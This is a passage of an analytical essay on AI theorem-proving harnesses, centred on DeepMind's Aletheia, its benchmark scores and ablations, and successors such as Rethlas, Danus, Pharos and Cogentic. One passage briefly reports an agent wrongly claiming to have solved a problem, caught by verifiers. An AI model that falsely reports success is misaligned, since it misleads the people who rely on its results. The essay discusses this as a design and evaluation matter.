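This seems to support Aletheia's design, since a separate revision that took fairly little computing time fixed an error from a huge first run. However, people found the fault and wrote the instruction. Nobody reports what would have happened if the model had received the same instruction at the start. The problem had also been public for six months, so the model might have seen a solution.

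The revision also introduced a small error. It describes the large central tiles as 44 × 44 squares, but the spaces they have to fill are 45 × 45, as the first draft said. The number of tiles is still right. Aletheia sends a revised proof back to its Verifier, which may catch errors like this.

### Why Aletheia's Olympiad score keeps changing

Aletheia has three reported overall scores on IMO-ProofBench Advanced. Feng and colleagues first reported 95.1% overall and 98.3% on the 29 problems it answered, then revised these to 93% and 96% in March. InfoQ's *Google's Aletheia Advances the State of the Art* gives about 91.9% without a source. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a paper on a small NVIDIA model, also lists 91.9% and cites the benchmark's public leaderboard as of 9 March.

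In the first version, DeepMind seems to have used Aletheia's score on answered problems as its overall score, and then adjusted for the missing problem a second time. Suppose Aletheia earned 193 points, which is 91.9% of the 210 available, as on the leaderboard. The 29 answered problems were worth 203 points, and 193 out of 203 is 95.07%, exactly the "overall" score in the first version before rounding. Multiplying that by 30/29 to adjust again gives 98.3%.

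If graders gave only whole points, the original figures can't be right, because no whole number of points is 95.07% of 210 or 98.3% of 203. The March figures fit a total of 195 points. The two extra points may come from regrading, but this is a guess.

Deep Think's best score was about 90%, so the correction cuts Aletheia's lead from five percentage points to two or three, which is less than the value of one problem.

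### How large is the loop's advantage?

The Olympiad benchmark is the cleaner comparison because neither system could search the web, but Aletheia's lead of less than one problem in 30 is too small to show that the loop produces better proofs. Luong and Mirrokni also report that Aletheia reached its score with less compute, which may be more important. However, Feng and colleagues say they can't precisely control how much compute Aletheia uses.

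The lead on the PhD-level exercises is about eight points. Whether that could be chance depends on the number of exercises, which DeepMind hasn't published. If there were 100, two equally good systems would differ by at least eight points about a quarter of the time, assuming their results were independent. Giving both systems the same exercises should reduce this noise. But Deep Think's score drops in several places as compute increases, and some of those drops are probably luck, since extra compute shouldn't normally make a model worse.

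Deep Think's 38% is the best of many results at different compute levels, while Aletheia has only one result, so the comparison favours Deep Think in this respect. But Aletheia has the advantage of search, so its larger lead on FutureMath could come from the loop, search, or both.

Aletheia's biggest advantage may be that it gives fewer wrong answers, which the overall scores also don't show. On FutureMath it gave about 10 wrong answers per 100 exercises. Deep Think would have given 62 if it had answered every exercise, but Feng and colleagues don't report how often it declined to answer.

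*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* has another comparison of one model with and without a loop. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.6% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced by itself and 24.8% in Huang and Yang's pipeline. The gain is 15 points out of 210:

| Problems | Points available | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | In Huang and Yang's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 new problems | 126 | 20 | 22 |
| 6 altered problems from the 2024 International Olympiad | 42 | 3 | 8 |
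| 6 problems from the 2025 USA Olympiad | 42 | 14 | 22 |

Only two of the extra 15 points came from new problems. The benchmark's designers suspect overfitting, meaning the model does better on problems like those it was trained on. The new problems may also be harder. Either way, a loop adds little when the model almost never writes a correct proof. The gold-medal version of Deep Think scored 65.7% on the same set, so better training and more thinking time helped far more than adding a loop to a weaker model.

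*Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports a larger gain from a loop that generates, verifies and refines proofs. Its model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. On IMO-ProofBench Advanced, its score rose from 40.7% after one round to 53.4% after five. But an AI graded the proofs, and each extra round added compute. On 19 of the 30 problems, the first round alone involved 8,192 checks, 64 for each of 128 proofs. The result shows that a loop can use more compute to raise scores, but not that other ways of using the compute would have done worse.

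### Deep Think on Aletheia's 13 Erdős problems

Feng and colleagues tested the loop more directly by giving Deep Think the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly. Both systems used the same base model. Deep Think used almost exactly twice as much compute per problem on average, and solved eight of the 13:

| How Aletheia had answered | Solved by Deep Think | Missed by Deep Think |
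|---|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 | – |
| New solution to part of the problem | 654 | 1040 |
| Solution that turned out to exist already | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | – |
| Published solution that Aletheia located | 333 | 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Deep Think missed five of the 13 problems, and Aletheia had found published solutions to four of those five. If the misses had fallen at random, at least four would have been among the five problems for which Aletheia had found a published solution only about 3% of the time. Deep Think solved seven of the other eight problems.

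Search is an obvious explanation for the gap. Deep Think had no tools when DeepMind measured its scaling curves, but Feng and colleagues don't say whether it had them in this experiment, which makes the loop's contribution hard to judge. If Deep Think had no tools, most of the gap probably comes from Aletheia's ability to look things up. If it did have them, the loop may have helped Aletheia search more persistently or recognise a relevant paper.

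The choice of problems creates a bias even if both systems could search. DeepMind picked these 13 because Aletheia had solved them, so Aletheia's score was bound to be 100%. Suppose the 700 problems included 22, each of which either system had a 60% chance of solving. Aletheia would solve about 13 of them. Deep Think would solve about eight of those 13, which is the result DeepMind got, even though the two systems were equally good. Deep Think would also solve about five of the nine that Aletheia had missed, but this experiment would not include those nine.

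The comparison of compute may have a similar bias. Aletheia stops as soon as its Verifier approves an answer, so its successful runs are likely to be shorter than its failed ones. If DeepMind averaged only over the 13 successes, it left out the compute Aletheia used on hundreds of problems it did not solve.

Deep Think also ran at only one setting, which Feng and colleagues call the IMO Gold scale, although they had used far more compute on the tiling problem. The experiment therefore shows that twice Aletheia's compute wasn't enough for Deep Think to match it on problems Aletheia had already solved. It didn't test ten or a hundred times the compute.

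The experiment is unfair to Aletheia in one respect, because it counts only correct answers and gives no credit for withholding doubtful ones.

### Deep Think on the research papers

The second ablation used the prompts behind five research papers to which Aletheia or Deep Think had contributed. This time the two systems used about the same total compute. Feng and colleagues say that people wrote the final version of every paper because, in their view, only a human can take responsibility for its contents.

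| Subject of the paper | What the AI contributed | Deep Think in the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic volumes | A better proof for one family of eigenweights | Reproduced the correct answer |
| Eigenweights in general | All the mathematics, from three prompts | Failed on all three |
| Independence polynomials | A proof from one prompt and an outline from another | Solved the first, failed on the more important second |
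| Generalised Erdős problem 1051 | The original proof and a suggested generalisation | Essentially succeeded |
| Dyadic bounds | The sharpest known bound for one step | Found a usable but weaker bound |

#### Eigenweights

The eigenweights paper is the best evidence for Aletheia in this experiment. Its background is a principle, published by Friedrich Hirzebruch in 1958, that compares a complicated symmetric space with a simpler companion space. Each space has Chern numbers, which measure how certain geometric structures twist over it. Hirzebruch showed that one space's Chern numbers are a fixed multiple of the other's. Mathematicians can interpret that multiple as a value of an L-function, a type of function that encodes information from number theory.

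Tony Feng, Zhiwei Yun and Wei Zhang studied an arithmetic version of this principle, in which a differential operator replaces the fixed multiple. The operator combines the derivatives of an L-function, and constants called eigenweights determine how it combines them. They had calculated some eigenweights but didn't know a formula for all of them.

The mathematicians submitted a problem about one family of eigenweights, whose answer they already knew, to an internal DeepMind benchmark. At first no model could solve it. Models made clear progress with more inference-time compute, and eventually the gold-medal version of Deep Think found the answer. The mathematicians liked its proof better than their own and used it in their paper. This line of research therefore began with a success for inference-time scaling, which DeepMind later judged insufficient.

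The team then asked Aletheia for the eigenweights in general, first for type A, one of the standard families of symmetry groups, and then for types C and D. Aletheia gave a fully correct solution each time, using tools from algebraic combinatorics, including identities for Schur polynomials, a family of symmetric polynomials. Feng, Yun and Zhang were unfamiliar with these techniques. The answers settled several questions that their paper had left open.

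Deep Think failed on all three prompts with the same base model as Aletheia and similar compute. This is a real difference, but it is weaker evidence than three unrelated failures would be. According to DeepMind's record of the interaction, Aletheia solved types C and D with a variant of the method it had used for type A. If Deep Think didn't find that method, that would explain all three failures.

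The case also does not show how the loop helped. The Verifier might have rejected several wrong solutions before the right one appeared, or search might have led Aletheia to the right techniques. The Generator might also have produced the right idea on its first attempt, in which case another run of Deep Think could have produced it too. A log of the rejected candidates would help decide between these explanations.

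#### The other papers

In their paper on independence polynomials, Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo sought lower bounds on the number of independent sets in a network, with each set weighted. In physics, these sets model the possible arrangements of gas molecules on the network's points when no two molecules can sit on neighbouring points. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think proved the key inequality for the first result. Aletheia could also prove it, as could GPT-5 Pro with some back and forth.

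Lee and Seo then studied a harder model with two types of molecule, in which molecules of different types don't repel each other. They gave several systems the same prompt and found only Aletheia's answer useful. It was an outline with several key lemmas and the idea of using certain "dual sets". They worked out the details and found simpler proofs for some parts. In other parts they kept only Aletheia's statements and proved them independently.

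Deep Think's failure on this prompt is hard to interpret as evidence that a checking step helps. Aletheia's advantage was a good plan, which the mathematicians had to turn into a rigorous proof. A Verifier can keep a system searching until it finds a better plan, but nothing published about this case shows that this happened.

The paper on dyadic bounds concerns robust Markov decision processes, which are models for making a series of decisions when the probabilities of the outcomes are themselves uncertain. Five computer scientists could prove that a standard algorithm for these problems is fast, provided that certain combinations of numbers fall into relatively few dyadic intervals. Each dyadic interval runs from one power of two to the next, such as 4 to 8 or 8 to 16.

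Carlo Pagano proved the claim using Siegel's lemma, a result from number theory that seems unrelated at first. Pagano then added the problem to an internal benchmark, where the gold-medal Deep Think also found a valid proof. Aletheia found another argument based on the same lemma, with a better bound than any person or other system had found. The authors used this argument in their paper. In the ablation, Deep Think's weaker bound still counted as a success because it was good enough for the algorithm.

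The interaction behind the generalised version of problem 1051 was too messy for the team to repeat exactly. Deep Think had suggested part of that generalisation, so its success in the ablation is unsurprising. Its success is also unsurprising for the arithmetic volumes, where the original proof had come from the gold-medal Deep Think, and for the first prompt on independence polynomials. The ablation is therefore most informative for the general eigenweights, the harder independence problem and the dyadic bounds, and Aletheia did better in all three cases.

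Selection is still a problem, because Aletheia's clearest wins over Deep Think come from a set of problems defined partly by Aletheia's own successes. Feng and colleagues write that the papers on eigenweights, independence polynomials and dyadic bounds grew out of unexpected successes in a wider effort to test AI on research problems. On most problems in that effort, no system made progress without human help.

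### What a fair test would look like

Neither ablation removes one part of Aletheia and leaves the rest in place. Replacing Aletheia with Deep Think takes away the Verifier, the Reviser and the repeated attempts all at once, and possibly search as well. A fair test would change these one at a time, using the same base model and the same total compute:

| Compare | With | To measure the effect of |
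|---|---|---|
| One long Deep Think run | Several shorter runs, from which the model picks its favourite | Repeated attempts |
| Several runs and a favourite | The same runs with a Verifier that can reject them all | Checking against a fixed standard |
| A Verifier that only accepts or restarts | The same system with a Reviser | Repairing proofs |
| The full loop without search | The full loop with search | Looking things up |

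The testers would have to choose the problems before running any system. They would need to count the compute spent on problems a system failed to solve, and report wrong answers separately from declined ones. The graders shouldn't know which system wrote each proof. Repeating the test at several levels of compute would show whether the loop's advantage grows, shrinks or disappears as Deep Think gets more time.

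If the true scores were 46% and 38%, as on the FutureMath chart, such a test would need about 600 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, treating the two systems' results as independent. Using the same problems for both systems would reduce that number, but experts would still have to grade hundreds of proofs for every row of the table. Exercises with known solutions would take much less work to grade than open research problems, but they would be a weaker test of research ability.

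DeepMind could first do a much smaller experiment by rerunning Aletheia on the 13 Erdős problems with the same November 2025 base model. If Aletheia solved all 13 again, selection could not explain much of its lead over Deep Think. If it solved only eight or nine, selection could explain most of the lead.

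## Whether stronger models make the loop unnecessary

Rerunning the November 2025 base model would show how much the loop added to that model, but not whether a newer model still needs the loop. There are two main views on whether it does.

On one view, a harness makes up for weaknesses that the next model won't have. A separate Verifier helps a model that overlooks its own errors, but once training has taught the model to catch them, the Verifier only adds computation. Supporters can appeal to Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which Miessler cites in *The Answer to the Harness Question*. Sutton argued that methods built on people's knowledge of a subject are repeatedly outperformed by general methods that improve with more computation. But the two general methods he named were learning and search, and a loop that writes proofs and rejects bad ones is a kind of search. His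 essay is therefore a better argument against detailed instructions on how to do mathematics than against checking. Miessler takes a middle position, that a harness should convey what the person wants to the model and otherwise not interfere.

On the other view, stronger models gain more from a harness because they can make use of longer runs, memory and checking. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) write in *RMA* that long proofs fail more often because the agent loses track of what remains to be proved than because the model can't find a valid next step. Liu defines a harness as a system for managing context, the text a model can see at once, and expects some harness to be necessary whenever a task doesn't fit in the context. According to Aarhus University, the strongest current systems for research mathematics are typically harnesses built on frontier models.

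Liu helped develop several of these harnesses but accepts part of the first view. As models improve, they learn to do the simpler parts of a harness's work themselves, and a harness designed for a weaker model can hold back a stronger one.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

The best evidence for the first view is a release by OpenAI in October 2026. An unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on 372 of them, and OpenAI published the results as 722 manuscripts. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model received a single prompt for most of the problems. Its success rate was about 9%, compared with 1.9% for Aletheia on the Erdős problems. The rates aren't comparable because the problems differ, but OpenAI's results are far more significant. One concerns Kakeya sets in four-dimensional space, which are sets that contain a line segment in every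 direction. Liu expects many of the results, if correct, to be publishable in top journals.

Within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen. The withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, whereas 68.5% of Aletheia's graded Erdős answers were fundamentally flawed. These rates are not directly comparable, because Aletheia's covers nearly every answer its Verifier approved, while OpenAI's covers only errors found quickly in papers it chose to publish. The eleven preprints in which OSVerify later found mistakes also came from this release.

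A single prompt doesn't show that the model worked without checking. A reasoning model can check its work before it answers, and a company can run the same prompt many times and filter the results. According to Liu, OpenAI also reviewed its results internally but missed the mistakes OSVerify found. About half of the results were still unverified at release.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how an Anthropic employee who wasn't trained in mathematics told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty subagents (agents that another agent starts) and wrote about 31 million tokens. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from about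 42% to more than 66%. Claude organised this search after one request, without the employee designing a loop. If stronger models routinely do this, engineers may no longer have to write the loop, even though the models still run something like it.

Gusev and Bernal Neira's own experiment also supports this. They gave off-the-shelf coding agents a topic, access to papers and tools, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. The agents succeeded where the researchers' earlier tools had failed. Newer models may explain much of this success, but the procedure also kept an important part of Aletheia's design by having a fresh agent review every result.

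### The same model with and without a harness

Liu's notes compare models on their own with the same or closely related models inside a harness. Rethlas is the generator-and-verifier agent discussed earlier. Danus runs several such agents at once and lets them share what they prove, and Pharos is a version of Danus rebuilt for stronger models. Two of the problems concern matroids, an abstract version of independence between vectors.

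| Problem | Model alone | Model in a harness |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | Rethlas with GPT-5.5: correct proof in 44 minutes |
| A 2017 conjecture about matroids | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: unfinished | Rethlas with GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 5 hours |
| "Tangent classes" of matroids | GPT-5.5 Pro: no progress | Danus with GPT-5.5: solved in about 5 days |
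| The Manin constant conjecture | GPT-6 Astra: needed many rounds of human guidance | Rethlas and OSVerify with GPT-6 Astra: proved without help |
| A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture | GPT-6 Astra Pro: no solution, even with expert guidance | Pharos with GPT-6 Astra: proved in 20 hours without help |

The Hartshorne conjecture is that projective space is the only smooth shape of its kind with a certain strong form of positive curvature. Shigefumi Mori proved it in 1979, but his proof relies on number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. The new problem was to find an algebraic proof that avoids them. This reduces to whether a shape that is positively curved on average along a given curve must contain a rational curve (one that a single parameter can trace) through every point of that curve.

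Pharos found a proof that uses jets. A jet describes the start of a path by a formula such as s + B₁t + B₂t², cut off at some power of t. The proof in *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle* (2026) collects the jets along the given curve into one space and does its calculations there.

Pharos's result is impressive, but the model it was compared with also had tools. The experts used GPT-6 Astra Pro through a web interface, which Liu counts as a general-purpose harness because it can search and run code. Pharos also ran seven workers for 20 hours. A closer comparison would run Astra in an ordinary coding agent with the same amount of computation and an instruction to continue until it had a proof.

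Selection affects some of the other rows too. The problem about tangent classes came from the mathematician Ronnie Cheng, who told Liu about a result that GPT-5.5 Pro had failed to prove. Cheng delayed posting the paper so that Liu's team could test its systems while the answer was still off the internet. Because the model alone had already failed when the problem was chosen, it is fairer to compare two harnesses. Danus solved the problem. Rethlas, whose loop resembles Aletheia's, tried it three times, and its own verifier rejected all three drafts.

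Zhao and colleagues tested their RMA agent on whole benchmarks rather than on problems picked one at a time. On SOOHAK Challenge Hard, a set of research-level problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 12.5% alone and 42.5% with RMA, while GPT-5.5 alone solved 35%. Adding RMA to Claude therefore gained 30 percentage points, more than the 22.5 gained by switching to GPT-5.5. On 300 Lean statements of research results that people had already proved, Claude Opus 4.8 alone succeeded on 121 and RMA on 213.

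DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, a harness announced in May 2026, scored 48% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had scored 19%. Tandemly's *The model scored 19%. The system scored 48%* (2026) credits the whole difference to the harness. But the co-mathematician can also call Deep Think, so some of the gain may come from Deep Think's extra reasoning.

### Problems that are too easy or too hard

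Both views can be right about different problems. Suppose a loop makes up to 20 independent attempts and its verifier never errs:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that the loop succeeds | Gain from the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 2 points |
| 5% | 64% | 59 points |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 50 points |
| 95% | Almost 100% | 5 points |

As models improve, each problem moves down the table, and the loop goes from barely helping to helping a great deal to helping little. The first view therefore eventually holds for any fixed set of problems. But mathematicians have an endless supply of harder problems, and some of these move from the top row into the second, where the loop helps most. AlphaProof Nexus's basic agent fits this pattern, since it solved nothing when it ran on smaller models.

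A loop can still improve results when the improvement is no longer worth the price. In First Proof's October round, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone but cost about fifty times as much. A harness can also make a cheap model more useful. Google (2026) announced in August that its Gemini 3.7 Flash model had solved seven open problems using Teamwork, a framework in which agents criticise each other's work for hours or days.

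None of these comparisons tests whether stronger models gain more from a harness. Such a test would need to run a weak model and a strong one on the same problems with equal computation, each with and without the same harness. The result would still depend on how hard the problems were.

### Keeping the lemmas

Aletheia starts from scratch after every critical flaw, which is wasteful for long proofs. Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas and each attempt at a lemma has an 80% chance of being right. A complete draft then has about a 1% chance of being right, so an agent would need about 87 drafts on average, or more than 1,700 attempts at lemmas. If the agent could keep each correct lemma and retry only the others, it would need about 25 attempts on average. This assumes that it knows from the start which lemmas it needs and can check them perfectly.

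Rethlas splits a hard problem into smaller goals, tries several such plans in parallel, and uses the difficulties found in each to inform the others. If every plan fails, it looks for the obstacles they have in common before making new ones. Its search tool finds theorems by content instead of by title, and covers 8.51 million mathematical statements from papers and textbooks. Rethlas turns search off in every other round so that the model also has to reason without it.

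Rethlas still keeps its whole argument in a single document, which two agents can't safely edit at once. Danus replaces the document with a graph of facts. Each fact is a statement with a proof that a verifier has accepted, and the graph records which facts depend on which. Three to nine workers each take a small problem and submit what they prove. If a fact turns out to be wrong, Danus removes it along with everything that depends on it. The main agent assigns the work but does no mathematics and has no tool for adding facts to the graph. Plans, examples and dead ends go into a separate memory that workers can read but must not treat as proved.

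In the run on tangent classes, Danus accepted 3,157 facts, of which the main theorem needed only 499. A proof that uses this many facts depends heavily on the verifier. If one fact in a hundred were wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that all 499 were right would be 0.7%. At one in a thousand, it would be 61%. Liu reports that Danus's verifier sometimes accepts wrong facts, which was one motivation for OSVerify. Turing Agent, the formalisation system that Chen and colleagues built, avoids this problem by having Lean check each claim before building on it.

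Software errors can also distort a shared record. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a search in which an agent wrongly claimed to have solved a problem. Verifiers based on Gemini and GPT rejected the proof for mathematical reasons. The one based on Claude returned a technical error, which the program saved as a third rejection. The proof was wrong, but the program would also record a rejection if a verifier failed this way while checking a correct proof.

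Pharos keeps Danus's graph, workers and verifier but drops several aids for weaker models. Danus's main agent consulted GPT-5.5 Pro every hour or two, while Pharos's main agent has no consultant. Pharos's workers spend one to two hours on each fact instead of about ten minutes. Pharos also gives its main agent a "route board" to keep it from losing track in a long run. This is a file that lists each approach, its status and what to try next. In November 2026 Guoxiong Gao, one of Pharos's developers, gave a talk at Stanford called "Does the harness still matter?"

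On the Hartshorne problem, Pharos explored seven main routes and accepted 273 facts, but the final proof used only four of those facts and combined ideas from two of the routes. When experts gave Pharos hints at the start of another run, it found the same proof in under 12 hours instead of 20.

### A coordinator that asks questions

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for people to steer. A mathematician talks to a project coordinator, which passes work to agents that search the literature, write proofs or run code. The agents share files, review one another's work and keep a record of failed attempts. If the reviewers can't settle part of an argument, the system marks that part in the draft for the mathematician.

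In their example, a user wants to prove upper bounds for variants of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can slide around a corner in a corridor. The coordinator first replies that two variants are still open, and asks which one the user means and whether the aim is to show that a known lower bound is the best possible. Work begins only after the user approves a written question and a list of goals.

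Such a conversation with the mathematician could have prevented many of Aletheia's 50 valid answers to the wrong question. One of RMA's four checks tries to catch the same fault automatically. It tests whether the proof interprets the problem in a way that makes it trivial, regardless of whether the proof is sound. This may work less well than asking the mathematician, but it doesn't require anyone to be available.

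The co-mathematician doesn't use Aletheia. Zheng and colleagues write that adding it would make the system considerably more powerful but would use more computation. They see Aletheia as a possible component of a larger workflow, since finding a proof is only one of that workflow's tasks.

### Cogentic and the Cohen–Lenstra papers

Google's Cogentic combines many of these ideas. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) reported that on 25 November 2026 Google Research posted six papers that Cogentic had produced from problem statements without help from mathematicians. One gives a method for factoring whole numbers that doesn't rely on unproved assumptions but is far too slow for practical use. A week later, DeepMind and Carlo Pagano posted two longer papers, 261 pages in total, on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture.

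The conjecture concerns number systems in which factorisation can fail to be unique. In the numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors can be broken down further. The class group of a number system measures how badly unique factorisation fails. Its 5-torsion consists of the elements that give zero when we add five copies together. Cohen and Lenstra predicted in 1984 that, across the systems built from square roots of negative numbers, the average number of such elements is exactly 2. Zero always counts, and a system with any other such element has at least five in total, so if the average is 2, at most a quarter of the systems can have any besides zero.

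Mathematicians had known the average for 3-torsion since 1971, but for 5-torsion they couldn't even show that it stays below some fixed limit. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) explains the main idea of the proof. If x is a 5-torsion element and y = 2x, then 2y = 4x = −x, because 5x = 0. So x, x and −y add up to zero, and so do y, y and x. Each relation involves three elements, as the definition of 3-torsion does, so Cogentic could replace one problem of degree five with two linked problems of degree three. It then used ergodic theory, which studies the long-run averages of moving systems, to show that the error terms cancel.

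Cogentic reached the exact value in stages. It first showed that the average grows at most very slowly, then that it stays bounded. After the team pushed it towards an exact answer, it proved that the average is more than 1 and finally that it is 2. Pagano understood the argument well enough to extract a general method only after this last result, and the agents then applied that method to other problems.

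According to 新智元, Cogentic's coordinator divides each round's work among several provers but must not guess the answer or favour a line of attack. One group of reviewers criticises each draft separately, and another compares all the drafts from a round to look for shared blind spots. Both groups treat every step as false and every citation as invented until they have good reason to accept it. If they reject a draft, Cogentic can still save any lemmas in it that pass a second check. It stores these in a permanent ledger and also records dead ends.

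The second group of reviewers responds to a weakness of Aletheia's design. If several drafts rely on the same false lemma, comparing them may reveal how much depends on it. The reviewers could still make the same mistake as the provers, because all of Cogentic runs on Gemini 4. Lean can catch such an error at the end. Cogentic translated the main theorems of both papers into Lean and checked them using no axioms beyond the standard three. Faisal reported that the code was not yet public on 5 December. DeepMind has promised to publish it. Until then, outsiders can't rerun the check or confirm that the Lean statements match the theorems in the papers, as Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) also notes.

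Neither Faisal nor 新智元 reports an attempt at the same problem by Gemini 4 alone, so the result shows what a strong model can do inside an elaborate harness, but not how much of that it could have done without one.

### Which parts of the February design survive

Aletheia itself has a successor, Aletheia2, which helped to digest Cogentic's long arguments and polish the papers. Working separately, it also improved a bound on 7-torsion. Other parts of the February design survive in systems by different teams:

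| Aletheia in February 2026 | In later systems |
|---|---|
| Separate steps for writing and checking | Kept in Rethlas, Danus, Pharos and Cogentic |
| Proofs written in ordinary language | Kept, though Cogentic also translates finished theorems into Lean |
| A general web search | Kept, and Rethlas adds a search engine for theorems |
| One Verifier with three possible verdicts | Cogentic uses two groups of reviewers, and OSVerify separates finding errors from judging them |
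| A separate Reviser | Dropped in Rethlas and Danus, where the agent that wrote a proof also repairs it |
| Critically flawed candidates discarded whole | Replaced in Cogentic, which saves any sound lemmas |
| No human input during a run | Now optional in Pharos, while the co-mathematician depends on it |

Liu offers a rule for predicting which parts will last. Detailed instructions and retrieval tricks make up for a model's weaknesses, so they tend to become unnecessary as models improve. Separate roles and a limit on how much each agent has to read don't obviously depend on how strong the model is. The change from Danus to Pharos fits this rule, but the people who formulated the rule also built both systems. A stricter test would be to remove the separate verifier from Pharos, give its workers the saved computation, and have mathematicians count the errors in the resulting proofs.
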